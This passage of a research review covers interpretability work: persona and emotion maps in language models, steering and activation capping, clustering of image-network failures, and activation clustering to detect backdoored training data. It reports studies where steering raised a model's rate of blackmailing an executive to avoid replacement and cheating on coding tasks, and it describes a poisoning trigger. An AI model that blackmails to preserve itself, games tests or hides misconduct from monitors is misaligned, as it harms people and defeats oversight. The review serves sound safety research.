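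Even with a broad sample, simplifying a network's representations can remove a feature the network needs, because that feature may account for little of the variance, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. In the bracket model, the simplified keys and queries clearly separated odd depths from even ones but blurred the difference between, say, depths 4 and 6. Consistent with this, when the simplified model made errors, it tended to attend to brackets an even number of positions away from the right one.

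Easy inputs can hide such an error. If a sequence has only one plausible partner at an even depth, a model can find it if it can distinguish even depths from odd ones, but if the sequence has brackets at depths 2, 4 and 6, the model needs the exact depth. The familiar structures in the test were all short, with at most 30 tokens, so they probably had fewer brackets that a model could confuse. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the simplified models also made mistakes on short sequences with unseen structures.

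Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the description to more varied data would narrow the gap in some cases. This is worth doing, but researchers then need another set of inputs for the test, because the added data are no longer new. Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. Some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed what those cells do.

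### Evidence from larger models

Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one component at a time, so their results don't show how large the gap would be in a modern chat model. Simplifying several components together could widen the gap, because the errors may add up.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied cases in which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's answer departed from a document it was supposed to follow. Removing one direction from the activations at layer 30 raised the number of answers that followed the document from 18 to 28 out of 30. This is evidence that the direction affects the answers, but it doesn't show that the direction is a sufficient description of the layer. Showing that would require removing everything else at the layer and getting the same outputs.

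The 30 cases were also selected, and their scoring is uncertain. The researchers chose cases where the original answer was unfaithful to the document, yet their keyword-based scoring counted 18 of them as faithful before the intervention. By that scoring, the intervention corrected 11 of the 12 unfaithful answers. When a language model scored the answers instead, the intervention corrected only 4 of 6.

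*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned to give wrong answers. The classifiers became unreliable on new inputs, even when those inputs were only rewordings of the same questions. The paper tested classifiers, not replacement, but its result suggests that any test of whether a description holds on new inputs should include reworded ones.

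### Reporting faithfulness on and off distribution

A report on faithfulness should let readers see where the simplified description works and where it breaks down. The following procedure would do this for the invented case of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests:

1. **Fit and freeze the description.** Compute the centres or components from one set of requests, choose their number using a second set, and change nothing after that.
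2. **State what the test replaces.** Give the layer, the token positions and the component. Replacing one token's vector is a much weaker test than replacing all of them, because the later layers can recover information from the other tokens.
3. **Choose the output to compare.** For this case it could be whether the model refuses. Comparing the full probabilities of the next token would also catch smaller changes.
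4. **Build several test sets.** Start with unused requests from the original collections. Then add reworded requests, requests from other collections, and inputs that differ in a specific way, such as another language or an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.
5. **Report accuracy and agreement separately for each set.** Two models can both be right 75% of the time and still give different yes-or-no answers on half of the inputs, if they make their mistakes in different places.
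6. **Include a baseline.** Replace every vector with the overall average and report the agreement. Random directions or randomly assigned clusters are useful further comparisons.
7. **Give the number of inputs and the uncertainty.** If 300 requests produce no disagreements, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 1%, and that limit applies only to requests of the same kind.

The results might look like this, with made-up figures. "Correct" means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

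| Test set | Original correct | Simplified correct | Same output | Same output, average vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections | 98% | 97% | 98% | 51% |
| Reworded | 96% | 90% | 91% | 52% |
| Another language | 93% | 70% | 72% | 54% |
| Attempts to evade safeguards | 60% | 75% | 65% | 58% |

In the last row, the simplified model refuses more harmful requests than the real one does, which an average over the four sets would hide. Its agreement with the real model there is only 7 points above the baseline, so we can learn little from the clusters about how the model responds to attacks.

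## Persona and emotion maps in language models

Replacement tests show whether a simplified description can reproduce a network's output. Steering shows only that moving the activations in some direction changes the output, so it is a weaker test, but it is much easier to run on a large chat model. Two 2026 studies combined steering with maps of a model's representations, with one study mapping characters and the other emotions.

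### A map of 275 characters

A chat model can answer as a pirate or a lawyer if told to, but by default it answers as a helpful AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character, or persona, in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their method had five steps:

1. List 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and write five instructions for each.
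2. Have the model answer 240 questions under each instruction, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
3. Have another language model judge whether each response plays the role fully, partly or not at all, and discard the failures.
4. Average the middle-layer activation vectors over all tokens of the remaining responses, keeping fully and partly played versions of a role separate.
5. Subtract the overall average from these role vectors and run PCA on them.

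Capturing 70% of the variance between role vectors took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to analysts and reviewers, and the order of the roles along it correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. The third component differed more between models, with a correlation of 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and almost none between Gemma and either of them.

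Lu and colleagues then ran the models without a role. The average activation was at the analyst end of the first component, within 3% of the edge of the range, but well inside the range on the next nine components. PCA had not used these responses, so their position is evidence that the first component measures similarity to the Assistant. But some of the role vectors came from partly played roles, in which the model still called itself an AI, and including them may have helped make this the main direction.

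The map shows averages, which are much less scattered than single responses. Suppose the averages for two roles lie 1 unit apart in some direction, and single responses scatter around them with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging 1,200 independent responses reduces the standard deviation to 0.14, so the roles look distinct on the map even though their responses overlap almost completely. In 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax.

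The evidence that training produced this structure is incomplete. The base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, gave nearly the same first three components as the chat version, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This suggests the structure came from the initial training on text. But the base model was given responses written by the chat version, and responses in the persona of a ghost use different words from those in the persona of an analyst. Some of the structure may therefore come from the wording, and repeating the analysis on a model with random weights would show how much.

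### Why a contrast vector works better than the first component

For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a direction they called the Assistant Axis instead of the first component. They computed it by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the average default response. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models.

They recommend this contrast vector because PCA finds the direction with the most variance, regardless of what that direction represents. In Llama 3.1 70B, the default responses were not at one end of the first component, so the component was a poor measure of similarity to the Assistant. Interventions along the first component also reduced harmful responses less than interventions along the contrast vector did.

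Finding a contrast vector proves nothing about how a model works, because two sets of responses almost always have different average activations. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar vector only as a measuring scale, "not as a canonical or unique Assistant-persona direction". The paper studied internal features that were almost inactive when the model answered as the Assistant, more active in role play and most active in stories. Steering with these features also moved the model along the scale, so the Assistant Axis may partly measure how much the model is writing fiction.

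### Steering along the Assistant Axis

To steer a model, researchers choose a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, then replace the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer with

$h' = h + \alpha v$

A map shows that activations differ between, say, pirates and analysts, and steering tests whether the output depends on that difference.

Lu and colleagues gave the models professional roles in which they usually still call themselves an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen invented human biographies, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters. Steering towards the Assistant made the models give fewer harmful answers when told to play harmful characters. In the base models, the same vector made completions of "My job is to" more likely to describe therapists and consultants, and less likely to describe a religious purpose.

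These effects are good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but weaker evidence for the name "Assistant", because the three models changed in different ways when pushed away from it. At high strengths, Llama and Gemma adopted a mystical, theatrical style, and output quality eventually fell. A large $\alpha$ can move the activations far outside their normal range, where the model's behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

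### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' position on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This movement occurred in all three models tested, with each of the three models used to simulate users.

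The user's latest message mattered most, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. Some of the movement could therefore be an appropriate change of tone, since a reply to a grieving person should differ from a reply about a spreadsheet.

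To test whether position matters for safety, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then sent it a harmful request. First-turn responses further from the Assistant were followed by more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained 15% to 27% of the variance. Angels and demons lay about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers, so distance alone is not enough to identify the character the model has adopted.

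*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models for persona drift in much longer, agentic coding sessions. Some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. The study judged drift from the models' answers, not their activations, so it does not contradict the earlier measurements. However, the stability found in short coding chats may not extend to long sessions.

### Activation capping

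Ordinary steering changes every activation vector by the same amount. Lu and colleagues developed a more selective method, activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the Assistant. If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted position along it, then

$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - h\cdot v)\,v$

With $\tau = 10$, a vector at position 7 along the axis moves to 10, and a vector at position 12 stays where it is. The components of each vector at right angles to the axis do not change.

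Capping activations in several adjacent layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without intervention, the three models in the study gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of them. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same evaluations, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones.

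The researchers also tried the chosen setting on a few longer conversations. In replays with simulated users in distress, the capped models suggested contact with other people, while the uncapped models encouraged isolation. Tests with real users, larger models and other languages would be more informative. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a separate Assistant vector for each language. The cosine similarity with the English vector averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little. The vectors for the second group were also about half as long. A direction and threshold set in English may therefore work poorly in languages with little training text.

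### A map of 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied similar methods to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for each emotion and without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onward. They then subtracted the average over all emotions and removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

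Sofroniew and colleagues used k-means to sort emotion vectors into ten clusters, which grouped joy with excitement, sadness with grief, and anger with hostility. They used UMAP only to display the clusters. In a PCA of the same vectors, the first component correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (valence), and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is (arousal). Only 45 of the emotions had such ratings.

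The researchers treat the map as a sanity check that the vectors contain meaningful information about emotions. They "do not regard these findings as particularly surprising", since a simple text-embedding model, or even the emotion words themselves, might give a similar structure.

A replication supports this caution. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, again using stories written by Claude. For comparison, Hollowell averaged Gemma's fixed vectors for each token, taken before any layer runs.

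| Measure | Token vectors alone | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The stories' vocabulary therefore already contained much of the map, although the layers strengthened valence and produced most of the arousal component. But arousal's correlation with the second component fell from 0.67 to a median of 0.43 with random sets of 27 emotions, and Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

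The ten clusters were also unstable. The adjusted Rand index between k-means runs with different random seeds averaged 0.69. Gemma's clusters matched those reported for Claude almost as well, at 0.66 on average, so much of the disagreement between the models could come from k-means. Broad families such as joy and anger recurred in both models, but the number ten and the exact boundaries have little support.

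Neither map shows that a vector responds to emotion rather than to a particular word. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with matched prompts, such as a message about taking a painkiller in which only the dose changed. Activation along the "afraid" vector rose when the dose was dangerous. This suggests, more strongly than the clusters do, that the model combines the details of a situation into something like a judgement of danger.

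### Steering preferences and misaligned behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They had it choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" vector and lower if they activated the "hostile" one.

They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the association found before steering. Because the vectors came from stories,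 this is also evidence that their effect extends to a different kind of input.

The effects on misaligned behaviour were larger. In one test, the model works at a fictional company and can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. In another, it is given programming tasks it can complete only by cheating. The strengths below are fractions of the average length of an activation vector.

| Steering | Blackmail, strength 0.05 | Cheating, strength 0.1 |
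|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | about 70% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | about 5% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | about 10% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | about 65% |

Without steering, the model blackmailed 22% of the time. Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, so general disruption of the model is an unlikely explanation. The blackmail result comes from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the test so readily that it never blackmailed. It is unknown how often these vectors would change behaviour in real use.

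The results also show why researchers need to measure more than one behaviour. As Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model more strongly towards "anger", its blackmail rate first rose and then fell. Under the strongest steering, the model became so angry in its reasoning that it exposed the executive's affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. A researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate would conclude that the stronger steering was safer. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with false or delusional claims, while steering away from them made it harsh.

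An emotion's position on the map was also not enough to predict the effect of steering towards it. "Happy" and "sad" lie at opposite ends of the valence component, but steering towards either one reduced blackmail.

### A probe for lasting emotions

The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that point. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting state, such as anger that a character feels while discussing something else. They trained a probe to identify 15 emotions in dialogues where characters expressed their feelings, hid them or talked about unrelated matters.

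On held-out dialogues, the probe's accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on a large collection of ordinary documents, the probe responded only weakly, and the passages with the strongest responses had little recognisable emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the probe may have learned quirks of its training dialogues. The held-out test could not reveal this because its dialogues came from the same sources. They add that a lasting state might still exist in a form their method can't detect.

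When Hollowell checked the story-based vectors on ordinary text, they picked out emotional passages. But for about half of the emotions, the strongest response was to a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. Researchers who use such vectors to monitor a model should therefore look at whole passages rather than the highest-scoring token.

### Emotions or situations

A vector for "desperate" comes from stories about desperate people, who usually have few options left. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the model may represent the situation, and that the emotion vector works because it overlaps with that representation. Using the same topics for every emotion does not separate the emotion from the situation, since the plot still has to make the character desperate.

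If the vector contains both an emotional part and a situational part, steering can't separate them either, because adding the vector changes both. Peiris points to cases in which the two seem to be distinct. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without making the model's text sound desperate. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "paranoia" and "perfectionist" vectors affected destructive actions in the same way, although only paranoia is an emotional state.

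The first of these cases is weak evidence, because people can also act out of desperation while sounding composed. The second is harder to explain by emotion alone, and Peiris suggests that both vectors put the model into a cautious, risk-aware context. As a direct test, Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors while a model hides its misconduct. Other methods have found features for concealment and manipulation in such episodes. If the emotion vectors' activations don't change during these episodes, a monitor based on them would miss the behaviour.

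This dispute is about what to call the vectors and when to rely on them, and it doesn't affect the finding that they change what the model does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) separately objects to the term "functional emotions", which Sofroniew and colleagues use without claiming that the model feels anything. In people and animals, emotions reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and the paper finds no such reorganisation in the evidence from Claude.

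### Different vectors with the same effect

If the later layers use only the first of two numbers in an activation vector, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) have exactly the same effect on the output, although the vectors point in very different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the output by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each activation. If a vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect, so we can't tell from behaviour which of them the model uses.

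Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They steered two models on five traits, such as politeness, and found that vectors from two different methods gave similar results, even when the cosine between the vectors was as low as −0.54. But this compares the steered outputs only with each other, and they would also look alike if neither vector had much effect.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the change from normal behaviour. Adding an emotion vector made a model much more likely to identify that emotion in a picture, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Vectors computed from text worked about as well as vectors computed from images, although the cosine between them was only 0.2 to 0.3. They could still work by the same mechanism, because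 two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.25 can share a component of length 0.5, which may be responsible for the effect.

Steering can also change behaviour for a simpler reason than its label suggests. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which steering along arousal changed how often models refused requests. Sun and colleagues propose that typical refusals use low-arousal words, which the steering makes more or less likely. If so, steering could change how often a model refuses without changing how it judges the request.

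The map gives some indication of when steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering succeeded more often when the differences between individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that clearer separation between the two groups of activations also predicted success, but describes this as a correlation that may not be causal. Checking both before steering is useful, especially for vectors built from averages, which can hide differences among the examples.

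Adding a vector shows that it can change behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing the vector is a better test of that. In the study of vision-language models, removing the directions spanned by six emotion vectors made the model much worse at recognising emotions than removing the same number of random directions did.

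## Grouping failures and detecting tampered training data

The persona and emotion maps began with labels researchers chose. Engineers who test image-processing networks often have no such labels, because they know which images a network got wrong but not why. A drowsiness detector might fail on 500 test images, some because the driver wears sunglasses and others because the picture is dark or the head is turned. If engineers can cluster the failures so that each cluster has one cause, they only need to look at a few images per cluster.

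Safety standards for road vehicles give carmakers a reason to group a network's failures. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) explain in *HUDD* that the standards require engineers to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe, and that high average accuracy is not enough. A test set may contain so few images of fully turned heads that a network can fail on all of them and still score well.

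### HUDD: clustering by relevance

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, introduced HUDD, which groups failing images by the neurons that contributed most to each wrong answer:

1. Run each failing image through the network, then work backwards from the answer to give every neuron a relevance score. The scores for one layer form a heatmap.
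2. Rescale each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1, and compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of heatmaps.
3. Cluster the images separately for each layer, using agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage. Choose the number of clusters with an automated form of the elbow method.
4. Keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
5. Look at a few images from each cluster and name what they have in common.
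6. Select new images that resemble the clusters, label them and retrain the network.

The backward pass divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If neuron $k$ has activation $a_k$ and feeds neuron $j$ through weight $w_{jk}$, then

$R_k = \sum_j \dfrac{a_k\,w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i\,w_{ji}^+}\,R_j$

where $w^+$ means that negative weights count as zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 10 receives input from two others, one with activation 3 and weight 1 and one with activation 1 and weight 2. They contribute 3 and 2, so they receive relevances of 6 and 4. A heatmap therefore differs from an activation vector, because a very active neuron gets no relevance if it did not contribute to the answer.

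To choose the layer, HUDD computes a score from the average distance $d_c$ between images in each cluster $c$. With $m$ clusters, $n_c$ images in cluster $c$ and $n$ images in total, the score is

$\dfrac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\dfrac{n_c}{n}\,d_c$

and the layer with the lowest score wins. This rule has a weakness. The sum is already a weighted average, so dividing it by $m$ again halves the score of a layer with twice as many clusters. Larger layers also tend to have larger distances. One layer in these networks has 43,264 relevance scores and another has 4,096, so if the scores differ by similar amounts in both, distances in the larger layer will be 3.25 times as long. The rule can therefore favour small layers with many clusters, even if they don't group the failures better.

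Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to six networks, four of them for monitoring drivers. For a network that classifies gaze direction, HUDD sorted 5,371 failures into 16 clusters. Some clusters contained eyes looking almost exactly between two of the eight directions. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no category, so retraining on more images could not have fixed the problem. Someone inspecting five images per cluster would look at 1.5% of this network's failures, and up to 23% for the other networks.

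Four of the networks used simulated images, so Fahmy and colleagues could check the clusters against the simulator's settings, such as head angle and eye openness. They counted a cluster as coherent if at least one setting varied at most half as much within it as among all failures. All clusters for the gaze and head-pose networks met this criterion, but only 57% did for the drowsiness detector. Because one such setting out of many is enough, some small clusters could meet it by chance. Applying the same test to randomly chosen groups of failures of the same sizes would help estimate how often that happens.

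### How much retraining gains from the clusters

HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster containing the most similar failure and limits how many images each cluster can take. For the head-pose network, it selected 481 of 4,700 new images for labelling. It then duplicated images from the smaller clusters until all clusters had equal weight, so that rare causes of failure would also influence the retraining.

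Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two baselines that labelled the same number of new images, chosen at random. One retrained the network on all of these images, and the other retrained it only on those the network got wrong. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

| Network | Before | After HUDD | After the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
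| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

The largest improvement, about 30 percentage points, came mostly from having more training images, since adding randomly selected images gained almost 29. Using the clusters to select images added between 0.3 and 2.1 points over random selection. This advantage may be somewhat inflated, because HUDD chose images that resembled failures in the test set and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set. The clusters are more useful for helping engineers understand the failures.

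### SAFE: clustering with another network's features

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a company may not have if it bought the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which doesn't need that access. SAFE passes the failing images through VGG-16, a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs called ImageNet. VGG-16 turns each image into 512 numbers, PCA reduces these to 256, and DBSCAN clusters the images using those 256.

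SAFE sets DBSCAN's radius by sorting every image's distance to its nearest neighbour and finding where the curve bends sharply. It then tries several minimum counts and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score. The minimum count affects whether engineers see rare failures. If only ten images show an eye in an unusual position, they can form a cluster when the minimum is ten or less, but DBSCAN may discard them as noise when it is higher.

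SAFE selects new images for retraining that are close to the core points of a cluster, which can follow an irregular shape better than a single centre can. Attaoui and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 35%.

SAFE's clusters were often more uniform than HUDD's. In the drowsiness detector, every SAFE cluster had at least one simulator setting whose variance was at least 90% lower than among all failures, compared with 29% of HUDD's clusters. But SAFE made about 26 clusters and HUDD made 14, and smaller clusters tend to vary less. For the eyeglasses detector, SAFE made two clusters and HUDD made 14 from a similar number of failures, so the number of clusters is a poor estimate of the number of causes.

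Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people could identify the cause shared by the images in a cluster. They showed 19 doctoral students random images from SAFE's clusters and asked them to pick from a list what the images had in common. The students were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen, although the differences were not statistically significant. Five images may well be enough to recognise a known cause, but an engineer facing an unfamiliar failure has no list to choose from.

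### The comparison of 99 pipelines

HUDD and SAFE differ in their features, their clustering algorithm and their use of dimension reduction, so comparing the two can't show which choice matters. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues tested these choices separately in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023). They combined 11 feature extraction methods with three options for dimension reduction (none, PCA or UMAP) and three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN), giving 99 pipelines. They tested six systems, which detected gaze, drowsiness, head pose, the occupants of a car's rear seats, steering angle and the position of other cars.

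The researchers created the failures themselves so that they would know the cause of each one. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. The nine alterations included darkness, blur, image noise, a hand over the face and, for the head-pose network, sunglasses. This gave 29 combinations of system and cause. They measured the clusters' purity and their coverage, the share of causes for which some cluster was at least 90% pure.

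The pipeline they recommend combines transfer learning (here, reusing VGG-16's features without further training) with UMAP and DBSCAN. Across the six systems, the clusters covered an average of 96.7% of the causes, and average purity, the share of a cluster's images with the same cause, was 94.3%. The pipeline missed one of the 29 causes, in the rear-seat system, which also had the lowest purity, at 79.7%.

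All four pretrained networks reached at least 90% coverage when combined with UMAP and DBSCAN, so the evidence doesn't depend on a single pipeline that may have come out best of 99 by luck. Training the networks further on each system's ordinary images made the clusters worse, probably because those images did not contain the injected causes and the networks lost features that would have revealed those causes.

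UMAP reduced the features to two dimensions before clustering. By comparing the clusters with known causes, the researchers could see that its distortions did little harm. UMAP mainly improved coverage. Among pipelines using pretrained features, the median was about 85% with UMAP and 55% without it. Some pipelines without dimension reduction produced equally pure clusters.

High purity came partly from splitting the causes into many small clusters. The recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it found, or about six per cause, and three-quarters of the clusters had at most 13 images. One pipeline with k-means made 19 clusters but found only 17 causes. Attaoui and colleagues estimate that the recommended pipeline saves 91% of the inspection work, assuming watching an animation of a whole cluster takes no longer than looking at one image. If engineers instead looked at five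 images from every cluster, they would inspect up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, saving about 56%.

The main results also came from sets in which each system's causes were equally common. When Attaoui and colleagues varied the frequencies, the recommended pipeline covered all the common causes but only 85% of those that made up less than 18% of the failures. No pipeline did well on causes below 5%. This is a serious gap in a safety analysis, because a rare failure can be the most dangerous.

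### Injected and natural failures

Real failures don't come with a known cause, so Attaoui and colleagues used simulator settings to identify likely causes for the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks, such as a head angle close to the boundary between two categories. The recommended pipeline's clusters covered all of these causes and were 87% pure. Clusters based on HUDD's heatmaps, with the same UMAP and DBSCAN steps, were 92% pure but covered only 91% of the causes. Coverage was easier to achieve in this test because a cause only had to be the most common one in at least one cluster.

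The heatmaps' better purity here suggests that the injected causes gave pretrained features an advantage. Darkness, blur and noise change the whole image, and a network trained on everyday photographs can easily detect such changes. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the answer. Two blurred faces may have very different heatmaps if one has a shadow over the mouth and the other over the eyes. For the injected failures, the researchers counted this as an error because both images were blurred, but the difference might be useful to an engineer who wants to know how the network reached its answers.

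Features taken from VGG-16 show what failing images have in common, but not how the tested network computes its answers. Two images could be close together in VGG-16's representation even if the tested network failed on them for different reasons.

The shared feature may be unrelated to the failures. Suppose a cluster consists entirely of drivers with glasses, and the network fails on 5% of drivers with glasses and 5% of drivers without them. The cluster is pure, but glasses don't make failure more likely. SAFE and HUDD cluster only the failures, so engineers should also check how often the network succeeds on images with the same feature. A stronger test is to add the feature to images the network handles correctly, or remove it from images it gets wrong. The 99-pipeline study created its failures by adding features to images the network had handled correctly, so it could identify those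 alterations as causes.

The 2025 case study *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* analyses the tested network's own activations using a vision-language model, which places images and text in a shared space. The study maps the network's activation vector for a failing image into that space and compares it with the vector that the vision-language model computes directly from the image. Unlike SAFE's clusters, this comparison helps determine whether the error arose in the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features, or in the head, the final part that turns them into an answer.

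### Newer ways of grouping test inputs

De Vita and colleagues cluster all the test inputs instead of only the failures. Their method, TOPOMAP, tries several projections and clustering algorithms, then trains a classifier to tell the resulting clusters apart and keeps the map whose clusters the classifier separates best. They leave out the tested network's activations because a map built from them would depend on how well that network had been trained. The same map can therefore be used for several networks.

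To test whether the map helps find failures, they introduced faults into networks and looked for inputs that exposed them. These inputs often fell in a few clusters. In the best case, choosing 9% of the inputs by cluster exposed a fault every time, compared with 65% of the time for a random 9%. These faults were also artificial, so the result shows that the map can make testing more efficient, but not that its clusters match the causes of natural failures.

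Other researchers use clusters to count faults. *CAFD* (2026) points out that many failures in a test set may come from only a few faults, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how good the tests are. It estimates the number of faults by extracting VGG-16 features from the failing images, reducing their dimensionality and clustering them with HDBSCAN. But the count depends on the settings. Similarly, SAFE and HUDD gave very different numbers of clusters for the eyeglasses detector.

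*SeFaR* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe the differences between pairs of images, then clusters the descriptions to find the features that most often accompany failures. This makes it easier for engineers to name each cluster, but it adds another model that can make mistakes. If the prompt names a particular feature, the descriptions may mention it more often for that reason alone. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) looks for recurring types of failure in the logs of autonomous systems, which could reveal situations that the designers of a test set never considered.

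### Activation clustering for poisoned data

Researchers can also use clustering to look for failures that someone has planted. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds mislabelled examples with a certain mark, or trigger, to the training data. The attacker might put a sticker on pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. The trained network then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but labels any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests won't reveal this, because their images don't contain the trigger.

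Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network gives genuine and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It recognises a genuine speed limit by its usual features, and a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Their method looks for this difference:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record each example's activation vector in the last hidden layer.
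2. Split the examples by label, so that all the supposed speed limits are together.
3. Reduce each group's vectors to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis, a linear projection that looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Divide each group into two clusters with k-means.
5. Inspect the smaller cluster for poisoned examples.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's internal representations separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave 58.6%, below the 90% that comes from calling every image genuine, so the separation came from the network. The method also reached 100% accuracy on traffic signs and on film reviews whose trigger was a fixed signature at the end.

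A class that naturally contains several kinds of object could have caused false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and the method still found nearly all the poisoned images. They suggest that the three digits, like the two kinds of bag in the clothing classifier, shared a label, so training did not require the network to separate them.

K-means returns two clusters even for clean data, so the hard part is deciding whether either one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues compared three tests. The first uses the clusters' relative sizes, because clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, while poisoned examples usually formed a small cluster. The second uses the silhouette score, which was usually higher for poisoned classes. The third retrains the network without the suspect cluster and checks how the new network classifies the removed examples.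 If it gives most of them a different label from the one in the data, they are probably poisoned.

Retraining was the most reliable but slowest test. In a class of warning signs that contained poisoned examples, the two clusters held 29% and 71% of the images, about the same split as in some clean classes. The silhouette score was 0.09 with or without the poisoned examples. But a network retrained without one of the clusters gave only 1% of the removed images their recorded label, compared with 100% for a cluster from the clean version of the class.

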